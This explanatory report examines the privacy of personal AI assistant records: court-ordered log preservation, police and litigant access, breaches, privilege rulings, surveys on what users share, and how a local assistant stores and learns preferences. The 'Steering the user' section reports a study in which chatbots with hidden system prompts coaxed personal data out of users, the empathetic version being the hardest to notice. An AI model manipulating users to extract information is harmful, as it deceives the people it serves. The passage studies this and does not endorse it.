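On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise have deleted. Thurrott's *OpenAI Must Turn Over ChatGPT Logs in New York Times Case* quotes this wording from a later ruling. The order affected everyone on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and most developers who build on OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days, but for more than four months it kept a secured copy of chats that these users had deleted from their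 accounts. The requirement ended on September 26, 2025, but a month later OpenAI was still storing some of the data from April to September because the *Times* wanted it.

The newspapers in the case also wanted to read chats, and first asked for 1.4 billion of them, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI had offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work. Wang refused, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary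 in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

Very few of the 20 million chats seem to have contained what the newspapers were looking for. OpenAI's expert found 24, or about one in 830,000, that reproduced articles word for word, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That count comes from OpenAI's side, and the newspapers had a legitimate interest in more than exact copies, such as close paraphrases. Even so, the great majority of the people whose chats these were had probably never asked ChatGPT about a newspaper.

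The practical danger to these users looks small. Only the newspapers' outside lawyers and consultants may see the logs, and they have no reason to identify anybody. A *Times* spokesperson told Fox News, in *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*, that nobody's privacy was at risk because OpenAI itself had anonymised the chats and a court order restricted their use. Wang likewise pointed to "multiple layers of protection". OpenAI's procedure removes names, passwords and similar details, but what remains of a long chat can still identify its writer.

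*OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) reports the newspapers' allegation that OpenAI had already compiled about 78 million anonymised chats before they sued, to measure how often its model copied protected work. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues that a company that cared about privacy would collect less data and delete it sooner. Earlier deletion would also leave fewer chats that a court could order the company to hand over.

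### Police and opponents in court

Other demands target one person. A *Washington Post* review, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026), found 12 court cases from the past two years that cited chatbot logs. The number of cases in which logs were collected must be higher, since police and litigants don't have to present everything they collect.

One of the 12 involved a teenager who had sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube over social media addiction. The companies' lawyers put his ChatGPT conversations into the public record, including one in which he asked what his father meant by a remark about settlement money. In Missouri, a student suspected of damaging 17 cars agreed to a search of his phone, where police found that he had asked ChatGPT on the night of the damage whether anyone could know it was him. He pleaded guilty. *When Conversations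 with AI Become Evidence* (Malkin, 2026) describes how federal prosecutors also cited the ChatGPT history of the man they charged with starting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles.

Police can also request a record from the provider. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. That is still only about one in ten million of its 800 million weekly users.

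Providers sometimes report users to the police. In 2026 OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida man who had spent months telling ChatGPT how he would rape and murder his former girlfriend. He had also been sending her anonymous messages, and he pleaded guilty to charges over the threats. Few people would have wanted OpenAI to keep quiet. After a mass shooting in British Columbia in February, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised because it had banned the alleged shooter's account without alerting the police. Such cases push providers to monitor users more closely and report them more often. No provider monitors conversations with a local assistant, which protects people with innocent secrets but would also protect someone like the man in Florida.

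Employers can access some users' records. Companies manage the ChatGPT and Claude accounts they give their staff, and Anthropic lets some administrators see employees' chats and files.

### Breaches and changed terms

In November 2025 hackers broke into Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI used to analyse traffic on its site. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) summarises a complaint that alleges the hackers took the names, email addresses and locations of thousands of users, along with technical details. The list does not include chats. The breach was mild compared with others, but most of the victims had probably never heard of Mixpanel.

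Radway and colleagues describe a theft from Gravy Analytics, a location data broker, that is a closer guide to what the theft of an assistant's records would be like. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission sanctioned the firm for selling data on people's movements without their consent, including visits to medical offices and places of worship. In 2025 hackers stole terabytes of its data, which came from thousands of apps, including dating apps and pregnancy trackers. Each app held one kind of information about its users, and the damage came from having it all in one place. A personal assistant combines information in the same way, and more useful assistants combine more of it.

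A record also outlasts the terms under which the user created it. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on individual users' chats and keep them for up to five years unless the user opted out. Until then it had mostly left such chats out of training. The change was fairly considerate, since users could refuse and it covered only new or resumed conversations, but somebody who had picked Claude for its old policy still had to notice the change and act on it. Meta's decision to use AI conversations for ads was a similar change.

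### Steering the user

A provider also writes the system prompt, which the user normally never sees, and can use it to influence what people say. Zhan and colleagues measured how well this works by randomly assigning 502 people to talk to one of twelve chatbots, which combined three open-weight models with four sets of hidden instructions. The ordinary chatbots had no special instructions. The direct ones asked for personal information at every turn, and the helpful ones answered the user's question before asking. The empathetic ones also asked, but offered emotional support, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

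More than 90% of the people who talked to a chatbot built to extract personal information disclosed some. When researchers instead showed people a form that promised a more personal chat in return for their details, 24% filled in any of it. People most often disclosed fairly harmless details, such as their age, hobbies and country, but some also revealed their income or health conditions.

The direct and helpful chatbots collected the most information, but their questions annoyed people, who found them excessive and often lied. The empathetic chatbots collected less, though still much more than the ordinary ones. Participants trusted the empathetic chatbots as much as the ordinary ones, and were more honest with them than with the direct and helpful ones. Of the 40 participants the team could confirm had given false details, 33 had talked to a direct or helpful chatbot and only four to an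 empathetic one.

The participants were paid volunteers in short conversations with research software, and the trial did not examine whether any company does this. But the method required no new training, only a paragraph or so of instructions, and the friendliest version was the hardest to notice. A provider that earns money from ads could use similar instructions to influence what a user buys, and a record of the user's fears and plans would help it choose which appeals to make. Of all the dangers of a company-held record, this one has the least evidence from real products, but it would also be the hardest for a user to detect.

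### What the providers' controls can do

Providers rightly point out that users have some control over their records. OpenAI and Anthropic let people delete their chats, opt out of having them used for training, and hold temporary conversations that stay out of their history. Loomba and Leong note that the GDPR requires a company to keep personal data accurate and lets people have errors corrected. California's privacy law, the CCPA, also gives a right to correction, and it counts a company's inferences about a person as personal information. In principle, then, a user can challenge an assistant's inferences about them as well as the information they gave it.

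Each of these controls helps against some dangers and leaves others alone:

| Control | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting chats | Theft, demands and training after the data has gone, usually within 30 days | Past training; copies that a court or the company's rules require it to keep |
| Training opt-out | Training on future chats | Storage, safety scanning, legal demands |
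| Temporary chats | Long storage and use in memory | Up to 30 days of storage, longer under a court order |
| Zero data retention | Theft of stored chats, and orders to hand them over | Whatever happens while the model is answering |
| Rights of access, correction and deletion | Errors that the user finds | Lawful demands; anything that happens before the user checks |

Zero data retention is a contract under which OpenAI or Anthropic stores neither the prompts nor the answers. It is the strongest of these controls, and the 2025 preservation order did not affect customers who had it because there was nothing to preserve. Both companies offer it only to selected businesses. An assistant on these terms could not store its memory on the provider's servers, but the user's device could store it and send a small part with each question. Companies could sell this arrangement to individuals.

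Temporary chats protect the user by making the assistant forget, so somebody who uses them for everything gives up personalisation. None of the controls in the table deals with steering or stops a company from changing its terms.

OpenAI said in November 2025 that it was working on encryption that would make messages unreadable even to itself, with automated checks for serious misuse. *The Washington Post*'s guide expresses doubt that such encryption can work for AI, because the company has to see a question to answer it. That is true of ordinary cloud services, and confidential computing is meant to get around this limitation.

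### Is a record safer in law at home?

In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that prosecutors could read documents a defendant had created with Claude, which appeared to be a new question in American law. Bradley Heppner, an executive under investigation for fraud, had used Claude to work out possible defences and then shared the results with his lawyers. The FBI seized about 31 of these documents when it searched his home.

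Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found that Claude is not a lawyer, which alone defeated the claim. He also found that the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect them, train on them and disclose them to others, including government authorities. The work product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit, but Rakoff read it as covering only work done by lawyers or at their request, and Heppner had acted on his own.

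A local model probably would not have saved Heppner, since it would not have been a lawyer either and the FBI would have seized his laptop. But it would have changed the question of confidentiality. Rakoff contrasted the chats with private notes that a client writes for a lawyer, because Heppner had first shared his with a third party. Rakoff also held that Heppner gave up any privilege over what his lawyers had told him by typing it into Claude. A local model involves no third party, so on this reasoning a user who types in a lawyer's advice has a much better chance of keeping it privileged.

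Other courts have ruled in favor of cloud users. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan held that a self-represented woman had not lost work product protection by using AI, because such systems are "tools, not persons", according to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*. In *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado court also protected a self-represented plaintiff's preparation, but required him to name the tool he used. Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* explains that the Colorado court did not follow *Heppner* because it was a criminal case, and the civil rules protect a party's own work as well as a lawyer's.

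Storing a record at home does little to protect it from a search of the home. Many of the transcripts in the *Post*'s 12 cases came from users' own phones and computers. In the United States, police generally need a warrant or the owner's consent to search a phone, and Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told Waldvogel and De Vynck that most people consent. People in a civil lawsuit must hand over relevant records wherever they keep them. In a Michigan case, a salesman had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted. The judge found compelling evidence that he had deliberately withheld information and ordered him to pay some of his former employer's legal fees.

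Keeping a record at home does change who receives the demand for it. A user who gets a request to search their phone knows about it, and can refuse or call a lawyer. When the request goes to a provider, the provider decides how to respond. Home storage also helps keep people's records out of disputes that have nothing to do with them. One order to OpenAI covered 20 million conversations. If those chats had been on their owners' devices, the newspapers would have had to pursue each owner separately, and it's hard to imagine a judge allowing that over 24 copied passages.

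Storing the record at home can leave the other people who appear in it with fewer rights, because the GDPR does not apply to what people do with data for purely personal or household purposes. If the assistant has stored the news that the user's sister is pregnant, she could in principle ask a provider in Europe to delete it, but she has no such right against a sibling who keeps the record at home.

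## Do people who care about privacy hold back the data an assistant needs?

Court orders, breaches and changed terms leave a careful person with an obvious remedy, which is to tell the company less. The argument for local assistants treats this remedy as a problem in its own right, because it leaves the most private people with the least helpful assistant. This catch-22 bundles together three claims:

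1. People who worry more about privacy share less with a cloud assistant.
2. Sharing less costs them a good deal of help.
3. They would share more with an assistant that ran on their own hardware.

All three have to hold before the catch-22 becomes a reason to build local assistants. If worried users share as little with an assistant on their own laptop as they do with ChatGPT, the local assistant protects their privacy better but is no more useful to them.

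### A small model of the trade-off

A little algebra shows how the claims fit together. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are made up. Suppose a user shares *d* units of personal data. The help this brings is worth *b* ln(1 + *d*) to them. Here *b* stands for how much they can gain from an assistant, and ln is the natural logarithm, a curve that flattens as it rises, so each further unit of data adds less than the one before. Each unit also costs the user *c* in worry and risk. The user's net gain is

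*b* ln(1 + *d*) − *c* × *d*

One more unit adds roughly *b*/(1 + *d*) to the benefit and *c* to the cost. The user keeps sharing until the two are equal, which happens at

*d* = *b*/*c* − 1

If *c* is as large as *b* or larger, the user shares nothing.

If *b* = 10, an unconcerned user with *c* = 1 shares 9 units and gets a net benefit of about 14.0, while a concerned user with *c* = 5 shares 1 unit and gets about 1.9. Suppose both instead use a local assistant that provides 80% of the benefit, so that *b* = 8, and that *c* = 1 for both when they share data with their own device. Each then shares 7 units and gets a net benefit of about 9.6, which is much better than before for the concerned user but worse for the unconcerned user.

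The concerned user would do better with the local assistant as long as its benefit stayed above about 35% of the cloud assistant's. But this assumes that the local assistant removes the worry. If the user finds it just as worrying, so that *c* stays at 5, they share 0.6 units and get a net benefit of only 0.8, which is less than with the cloud.

| User | Cloud assistant | Local assistant that eases the worry | Local assistant that doesn't |
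|---|---|---|---|
| Unconcerned (*c* = 1) | Shares 9, nets 14.0 | Shares 7, nets 9.6 | Shares 7, nets 9.6 |
| Concerned (*c* = 5) | Shares 1, nets 1.9 | Shares 7, nets 9.6 | Shares 0.6, nets 0.8 |

The logarithm also makes small amounts of data look useful. The concerned user shares a ninth as much with the cloud assistant as the unconcerned one and still gets 30% of the help. That is realistic for advice and conversation, where the first few relevant records provide most of the benefit. But an assistant can't find a friend's restaurant tip without the message that contains it, so for tasks like that, holding back data reduces the help more than the model suggests.

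### Why some people don't use chatbots

If worry about privacy keeps people away from assistants, those who never use them should be the most worried. For *AI is from the devil*, Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues (2025) surveyed 422 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Of these, 138 used only cloud chatbots such as ChatGPT, 122 used both cloud chatbots and a local model, 41 used only a local model, and 121 used no chatbot.

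Non-users did worry more than users. Three-quarters of them would be at least moderately worried if a cloud chatbot had information about their physical health, compared with fewer than half of users. Non-users were also more worried about mental health, daily habits, dating, and drinking or similar consumption. The gap was smaller for money, family and opinions, and it shrank when the researchers asked about specific details such as a person's home town.

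Most of the non-users who explained why they didn't use chatbots gave reasons other than privacy. Of these 103 people, 65% had no need for a chatbot or had never had the opportunity to use one. Only 10% cited a lack of trust, which included doubts about whether the answers were correct. Another 8% didn't know how to use a chatbot, 7% preferred dealing with people, 6% had ethical objections and 4% were afraid.

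In the small model, most non-users have a low *b* rather than a high *c*. They see little to gain, and a local assistant doesn't change that. Some people may also worry about chatbots partly because they don't use them, rather than the other way round.

A rough calculation suggests that distrust alone keeps few people away from chatbots. In the team's first screening of 1,993 people, 7% did not use them. If a tenth of those stay away out of distrust, they are less than 1% of the people screened. The true share is probably higher, since people who guard their privacy closely are unlikely to answer personal questions on a website for a few pounds. Most of the studies in this section recruited participants that way, so they provide the least evidence about the people whom the catch-22 describes best.

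### What users keep from their chatbots

The catch-22 may matter more among people who already use chatbots but keep things from them. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, asked 211 regular users in the UK which of eight protective habits they had ever practised. On average, they had practised 1.4. About 31% had deleted their chat history, and 27% had removed sensitive details from their prompts. Only 7% had opted out of having their chats used to train models. Fewer than a third knew they could opt out, and most of those who knew had not done so.

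Some people who limited what they shared kept sensitive subjects away from the chatbot altogether. Others replaced names and email addresses with placeholders, or reworded a question until it no longer described their own situation. Most felt that this was enough, but six people said that holding back information made the answers less relevant. One of them worked hard to keep personal information out and found the replies "too generic". The researchers had asked an open question about privacy difficulties, so other people may have had the same experience without mentioning it.

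Malki and colleagues also asked which kinds of information people would share if it were relevant to their task. The answers varied enormously.

| Information | Users not at all willing to share it |
|---|---|
| Personality and interests | 6% |
| Religion or political affiliation | 17% |
| Health and medical history | 21% |
| Personal life and relationships | 33% |
| Work content | 48% |
| Contact details that identify the user | 66% |
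| Personal photos | 70% |
| Banking details | 93% |

An assistant needs the information at the top of the table for ordinary conversation, and nearly everybody will share some of it. Errands depend on the information further down, such as the photo of a number plate used for the tyre-shop request and the names and contact details needed for the dinner booking. People are most reluctant to share where the previous evidence suggested that a full record helps most. This supports the catch-22 better than the figures on non-users do, but the question was about sharing things in a chat. Somebody who would never paste a family photo into ChatGPT may still connect a whole photo library with one tap.

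American users make a similar distinction. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026), in *From Awareness to Practice*, surveyed 267 of them and found that they were generally not very comfortable sharing personal data. They were most cautious about credit card, social security and phone numbers and more comfortable sharing their preferences. Their experience with chatbots affected their comfort more than their age, gender or education did.

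An assistant's memory gives users more to consider because it keeps what they say. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory. Most were students, and those who gave their age were between 19 and 27. They liked not having to repeat themselves, and some liked the idea of a chatbot that knew them. They worried about leaks, about profiles that could be used for advertising or scams, and about software combining harmless facts to identify someone.

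Many of the interviewees let the chatbot remember coding formats, writing habits and course material, but withheld bank card numbers, home addresses, political views and unpublished research. One removed identifying details before typing anything in and also refused to use memory at all, preferring to keep each conversation separate. Another doubted that deleting a memory in the app removed it from the company's database.

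Their rules were often based on a mistaken idea of how the feature works. Several thought ChatGPT remembered things only within one chat window, which could lead someone to reveal more than they meant to. Others thought their chats went straight into the model's training, which could make them more guarded than they needed to be. Eighteen interviews can't show how common this is, but they do show that people hold information back by category, so a cautious user's assistant can have a lot of information about their writing style and very little about their life.

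### People who run a local model tell the cloud more

In Zufferey and colleagues' survey, 122 people used both ChatGPT and a model they ran themselves. They told ChatGPT much more than other people did, even though half of them gave privacy as a reason for running their own model.

| Information | Never share it with cloud services: cloud-only users | Never share it with cloud services: people who also run a local model |
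|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 39.1% | 18.0% |
| Mental health | 54.3% | 19.7% |
| Wealth | 61.6% | 36.1% |
| Religion | 62.3% | 29.5% |
| Sex and dating | 68.1% | 40.2% |

They were no less worried than the cloud-only users about what cloud services might know. But they were enthusiastic about assistants in general and used the cloud services more. Over 70% used them at least once a day, compared with 42% of the cloud-only group. They also used them for more purposes, including emotional support (40% against 12%).

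The small model can reproduce this pattern even if no one is confused. If the enthusiast and the casual user are equally worried (*c* = 5), but the enthusiast has three times as much to gain (*b* = 30 rather than 10), the enthusiast shares 5 units and the casual user shares 1.

Availability was the most common reason for running a local model, named by 59% of those who used both local and non-local models. Privacy was named by 50%, performance by 36% and price by 33%. Respondents chose these reasons from a list, so some may have ticked privacy only because it was there. Across the 21 countries with the most respondents in the first screening, local models were more common where internet connections were slower.

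None of this shows whether people confide more in a local model, because the researchers told respondents to leave their local model out of their answers about sharing, on the ground that it raised no privacy issue. The 41 people who used only a local model come closest to the private person the catch-22 describes, but there is no data on what they share with it.

Some people may also be in the wrong group. In the first screening, 36% of people who used cloud chatbots said they also ran a model locally, and in South Africa the figure was 60%. Those are high shares for something fairly technical. Some people may have counted an ordinary chatbot app on their phone as a local model, and the researchers did not ask which model or software anyone used.

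### The privacy paradox

Researchers have long noticed that people say they care about privacy and then give their data away, a gap they call the privacy paradox. In Zufferey and colleagues' survey, 53% of the people who explained what would make them stop using cloud chatbots gave a privacy reason, such as a leak or the sale of their data. Some said they would stop if the company stored their personal data, which chatbot companies already do.

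The first claim of the catch-22 would be false if people's stated concern about privacy had little to do with their behaviour. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tests this indirectly. It used language models to predict how 1,000 people from five earlier studies, including Zufferey and colleagues' survey, had answered questions about sharing data. The models received either no information about the person or some mix of demographic details, experience with AI and stated attitudes to privacy.

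Given no information about a person, four leading models matched 33.9% of the answers of highly concerned people and 39.9% of the answers of people with average concern and average experience. Without that information, a model predicts the answers of an average person, and Flemings and Annavaram attribute the lower score to concerned people being more restrictive than average. This suggests that more concerned people do share less. But the models also did badly on people with low concern, matching about 35% to 36% of their answers, so much of the gap may reflect that unusual people are harder to predict.

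Information about a person's attitudes improved the models' predictions somewhat, but stated attitudes alone often predicted answers less well than experience with AI alone, which the researchers attributed to the privacy paradox. Combining the two raised the score for highly concerned people with moderate experience from 33.9% to 42.4%, the largest gain of any group. No model did well overall. The best reached 40.4% across all participants, on scales where a random guess would be right about a quarter of the time. What people say about privacy therefore seems to predict what they share only weakly. Most of the behaviour in these studies was also measured by questionnaire, so the studies may miss part of the gap between what people say and what they do.

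People can show the privacy paradox for several reasons, and a local assistant would help with only some of them. One reason is that they deliberately trade privacy for help. The concerned user in the small model worries five times as much as the unconcerned one but still shares a unit of data because the help is worth it. That choice is consistent with their concern, and such a person would share more if sharing carried less privacy risk.

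Another reason is resignation. One of Malki and colleagues' participants thought that avoiding chatbots offered no protection, because "you're still hoovered up as a data point". Someone who believes companies already know everything may see no point in holding back one more fact or in moving to a local assistant, and may share freely while resenting it.

Some people also misunderstand what their privacy choices do. In the same survey, 36% thought that opting out of training would remove what a model had already learned from their chats, and just over half thought that deleting their chats would eventually do so. People who believe they have protected themselves have less reason to look for another assistant.

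How much concern people express also depends on the question. In Zufferey and colleagues' survey, about 65% of cloud-only users were slightly worried or not worried at all about a chatbot having information on their political views. When asked about a list of the parties and causes they had voted for or supported, only 20% were very comfortable sharing it. People who seem relaxed about their data may just not have pictured a particular piece of it. That is especially hard to do with a connected inbox, since nobody remembers everything in it.

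### What happens as people get used to an assistant

People use a personal assistant every day, but a survey records their views at only one moment. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that had access to their earlier conversations, one that had a summary of a personal questionnaire they had filled in, or one that had no information about them.

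The number of personal details in the chat logs rose from day to day in all three groups, and somewhat faster with the chatbot that remembered. Over the five days, people told that chatbot an average of 3.3 personal details per conversation and the one without memory 3.0, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The three groups reported sharing about equally intimate things. Either people had not noticed telling the remembering chatbot more, or the extra details were too minor to matter to them.

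Memory did not put these participants off sharing. They did not find the chatbots with personal data creepier, nor did they feel more regret about what they had shared. By the end, participants in general also thought it more acceptable to share intimate information with AI than they had at the start. This counts against the idea that a cloud assistant with memory discourages people from giving it data, at least for ordinary users.

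The study is weaker evidence about people who worry about privacy. Everyone in it had answered a personal questionnaire, which took 26 minutes on average, and had agreed to five days of conversation about their relationships. Anyone who minded that had probably dropped out before the first session. The counts were also exploratory, meaning the team had not committed to that analysis in advance. Still, the results suggest that familiarity makes people more comfortable sharing, whether or not the actual risk has changed.

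### Feeling in control

A sense of control can also lead people to share more. In experiments by Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (*Misplaced Confidences*, 2013), students answered personal questions, some of them intrusive, for possible publication. Students with more control over whether their answers would appear were more willing to disclose, even when strangers were just as likely, or more likely, to see the answers. They reacted to their control over releasing the information and paid less attention to what others could do with it afterwards.

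This result has mixed implications for local assistants. If control makes people more forthcoming, a local assistant should receive more data, as the catch-22 requires, because owning the machine that holds the record gives users about as much control as they can have. But a well-designed settings page could produce the same feeling of control. A cloud provider that shows users a summary of their memories, with a delete button beside each one, might get them to open up while it still holds the data. A user who feels safe may also tell a local assistant things that it later passes on to somebody else.

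*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on AI agents passing on personal information. In it, 450 Americans entered real information about themselves, including facts they did not want certain people to know. An AI agent then spoke for each participant in a group chat, either a work meeting with two colleagues or a discussion of a family trip with two relatives. Software played the colleagues and relatives.

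The study had nine groups of 50 people, one for each combination of what the agent could read and when it needed approval. The agent could read all of the participant's information, everything except the sensitive facts, or none of it. It needed approval for every message, only for messages that a detector had marked as sensitive, or for none.

People were most concerned about the agents with full access, trusted them least, and were least willing to use them. Withholding sensitive facts lowered concern by 1.39 points on the survey scale, and withholding all personal facts lowered it by 2.07. Willingness to use the agent rose by about a point in both cases, so people were about as willing to use an agent that had only non-sensitive facts about them as one that had none.

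People whose agent asked for approval only on sensitive messages were less concerned and trusted the agent more than those who had to approve every message. They also felt more in control, although they made fewer decisions. They were somewhat better at noticing leaks too: 68% correctly recognised them, compared with 62% of people who approved everything and 58% of people who approved nothing. Constant requests for approval probably wear people out, so they stop reading.

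Every participant whose agent had full access saw at least one sensitive fact in its messages, so the experiment mostly measured how people react when software reveals their secrets or is about to. In every case, the risk was that colleagues or relatives would find out. The same agent running on the participant's own laptop would have produced the same messages for the same people. The experiment does suggest why someone might withhold information from an assistant that acts for them, and why running it on their own device wouldn't persuade them to share more.

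### Does it matter to people where the processing happens?

The most direct test of the catch-22 would change only where the assistant runs and see whether people tell it more. Bozkir and Kasneci (2025), in *Exploring User Acceptance and Concerns toward LLM-powered Conversational Agents*, come close to doing the first part. They described a speech assistant in a virtual or mixed reality headset to 1,036 people living in Germany. They randomly told each person that the headset, the user's own server, or the provider's cloud would process the speech. They also varied the kind of headset and whether the assistant used a language model, but they combined all these conditions at random, so comparing the three locations isolates the effect of location.

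The researchers expected people to accept the cloud version less, but found no significant difference. On a scale from 1 to 5, concern about security and privacy averaged 3.64 for processing on the device, 3.67 for the user's own server and 3.76 for the cloud. Trust averaged 2.67, 2.68 and 2.61, and intention to use the assistant averaged 2.81, 2.89 and 2.77. The cloud scored slightly worse on all three measures, so there may be a small effect. But with about 345 people per processing location, they would probably have detected a difference of a quarter of a point.

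In the small model, this is evidence that *c* does not fall just because the processing moves to the home. Bozkir and Kasneci suggest that people may have resigned themselves to losing their data, or that they may mind other people seeing it more than which computer handles it. One line about processing location may also have made little impression compared with a headset that has cameras and microphones. The participants only imagined using the assistant, and the researchers did not measure what they would tell it.

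*Let's Do It at My Place Instead?*, an older experiment on personalised services, tested whether people behave as though personalisation on their own smartphone is more private, rather than relying on what they say. It compared the smartphone with three remote providers: Amazon, a fictitious company called American Personalization, and an unnamed "Cloud". The smartphone version raised the fewest concerns, but participants did not think it protected them better, and they gave roughly the same amount of personal data in all four conditions.

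That experiment predates today's assistants, and personalised recommendations need far less data than an assistant that reads mail and makes bookings. Participants also had little to lose by answering. But the experiment is the closest thing to a direct test, and its result goes against the claim that people share more when processing is local.

No published experiment appears to have tested the claim with a language-model assistant, though one would not be hard to run. Researchers could give everyone the same assistant, with the same quality of answers, and tell a random half that it ran entirely on their own machine. For several weeks, they could measure what people typed, which accounts they connected and which subjects they avoided, paying particular attention to those who were most worried about privacy at the start. They would have to recruit somewhere other than a paid-survey site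 to find enough of those people. If the most worried people shared more when told the assistant was local, that would be a strong reason to build local assistants. If they didn't, a local assistant would still protect whatever they chose to tell it, but its makers could not promise that it would know them better.

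## How does an assistant learn a user's preferences without sending data away?

A local assistant learns about its user in the same ways as a cloud assistant, through saved notes, retrieval, access to apps and sometimes fine-tuning, but the files and calculations stay on hardware the user controls. *OpenJarvis* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) divides such an assistant into five parts: a language model; an engine that runs the model on the user's hardware; an agent, which is the loop of instructions that decides what to do next; tools and memory; and a learning part that improves the other four.

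### A model small enough to download

The user starts by downloading an open-weight model. Programs that do this are popular, and one of them, Ollama, is downloaded over 52 million times a month, according to *As We May Search* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026).

The main obstacle is the size of the model. Developers usually publish each parameter as a 16-bit number, so a model with 3 billion parameters takes up 6 gigabytes. In tests for *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) found that iOS shuts down any app that uses more than about 6 of the iPhone 17 Pro's 12 gigabytes of memory.

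Quantisation shrinks the model by rounding. The software takes the parameters in groups of, say, 64, and gives each group a scale *s* and an offset *β*. It then stores each parameter *w* as a whole number *q* from 0 to 15, which needs only 4 bits, so that

*w* ≈ *s* × *q* + *β*

Suppose the parameters in one group run from −0.30 to 0.45. The offset is −0.30 and the scale is 0.75/15 = 0.05. A parameter of 0.12 is 8.4 steps above the offset, so the software stores it as 8 and reads it back as 0.10. No parameter in this group is off by more than half a step, or 0.025. Each parameter takes about 4.5 bits, including its share of the scales and offsets, so the model shrinks from 6 gigabytes to about 1.7. A model with 30 billion parameters would need about 17 gigabytes, which is too much for an iPhone but not for a powerful desktop computer.

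At this point the assistant runs the same model that every other user downloaded. It can write a polite message to a sister, but it has no information about this user's sister.

### An index of the user's messages

To be able to find the friend's old restaurant tip, the software cuts the user's messages, emails and files into short passages before any request arrives, and a small embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that embedding models built for this purpose need less than 200 megabytes of memory. If each passage becomes 384 one-byte numbers, an index of 100,000 passages takes up about 38 megabytes, or roughly as much as a dozen photos.

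When the user makes the request, the embedding model turns it into numbers as well, and the software compares it with every passage. A common measure multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

similarity = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …

With lists of only two numbers, the request might be (0.8, 0.6) and the friend's message about a quiet place by the canal (0.9, 0.44). Their similarity is 0.72 + 0.26 = 0.98. A message about a broken boiler at (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0. The software copies the passages with the highest scores into the prompt. For the calendar, it can look up Thursday and Friday directly, without using similarity.

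On a phone, it helps to use the language model as little as possible, since it is the slowest part. In *SmartRAG*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that runs entirely on ordinary smartphones. It uses its 1.7-billion-parameter model only to label records, plan searches and write the answer, and lighter software does the rest.

Another way to save resources is to store less. *From Volume to Value* (2026) argues that a phone can't keep everything it records about its owner, and proposes a memory that keeps only records relevant to the owner's preferences. That suits ordinary conversation, but it could discard a friend's restaurant tip.

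### A memory file the user can edit

Facts that apply to many requests can go in a plain text file, which the software pastes into every prompt. For this user, it might contain three lines:

- Cannot eat gluten.
- Prefers quiet restaurants to bars.
- Usually sees sister on weekday evenings.

The model now receives the file, the matching messages, the calendar entries and the request, and proposes Friday at the place by the canal. Once the user agrees, the agent books the table and writes to the sister. In this example, only the booking and that message leave the user's hardware.

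The assistant can learn from feedback. If the user says afterwards that the place was too expensive, the software can add a line about price to the file. The user can open the file and change that line, and the next prompt will contain the corrected version. Unlike ChatGPT's summary of its memory, a local file can be the complete list of saved facts, so if the assistant wrongly concludes that the gluten allergy has gone, the user can find the mistake there.

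As with Gemini's connected apps, a user who wants the assistant to forget something has to delete it in more than one place: the file, the index and any backups.

### Training a few added parameters at home

An assistant may draft a message to the user's sister that sounds too formal. The software could include some of the user's old messages in the prompt as examples. It could also fine-tune the model on them, so that it picks up the user's style without a longer prompt.

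Training all of a model's parameters takes several times as much memory as running it. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this by training a small set of extra parameters. Most of a model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million numbers. *B* could have 2,048 rows and 8 columns, and *A* 8 rows and 2,048 columns, for a total of 32,768 numbers, less than 1% as many. During training, the software adjusts *B* and *A* to make the model better at predicting messages the user wrote. The finished adapter takes up only a few megabytes.

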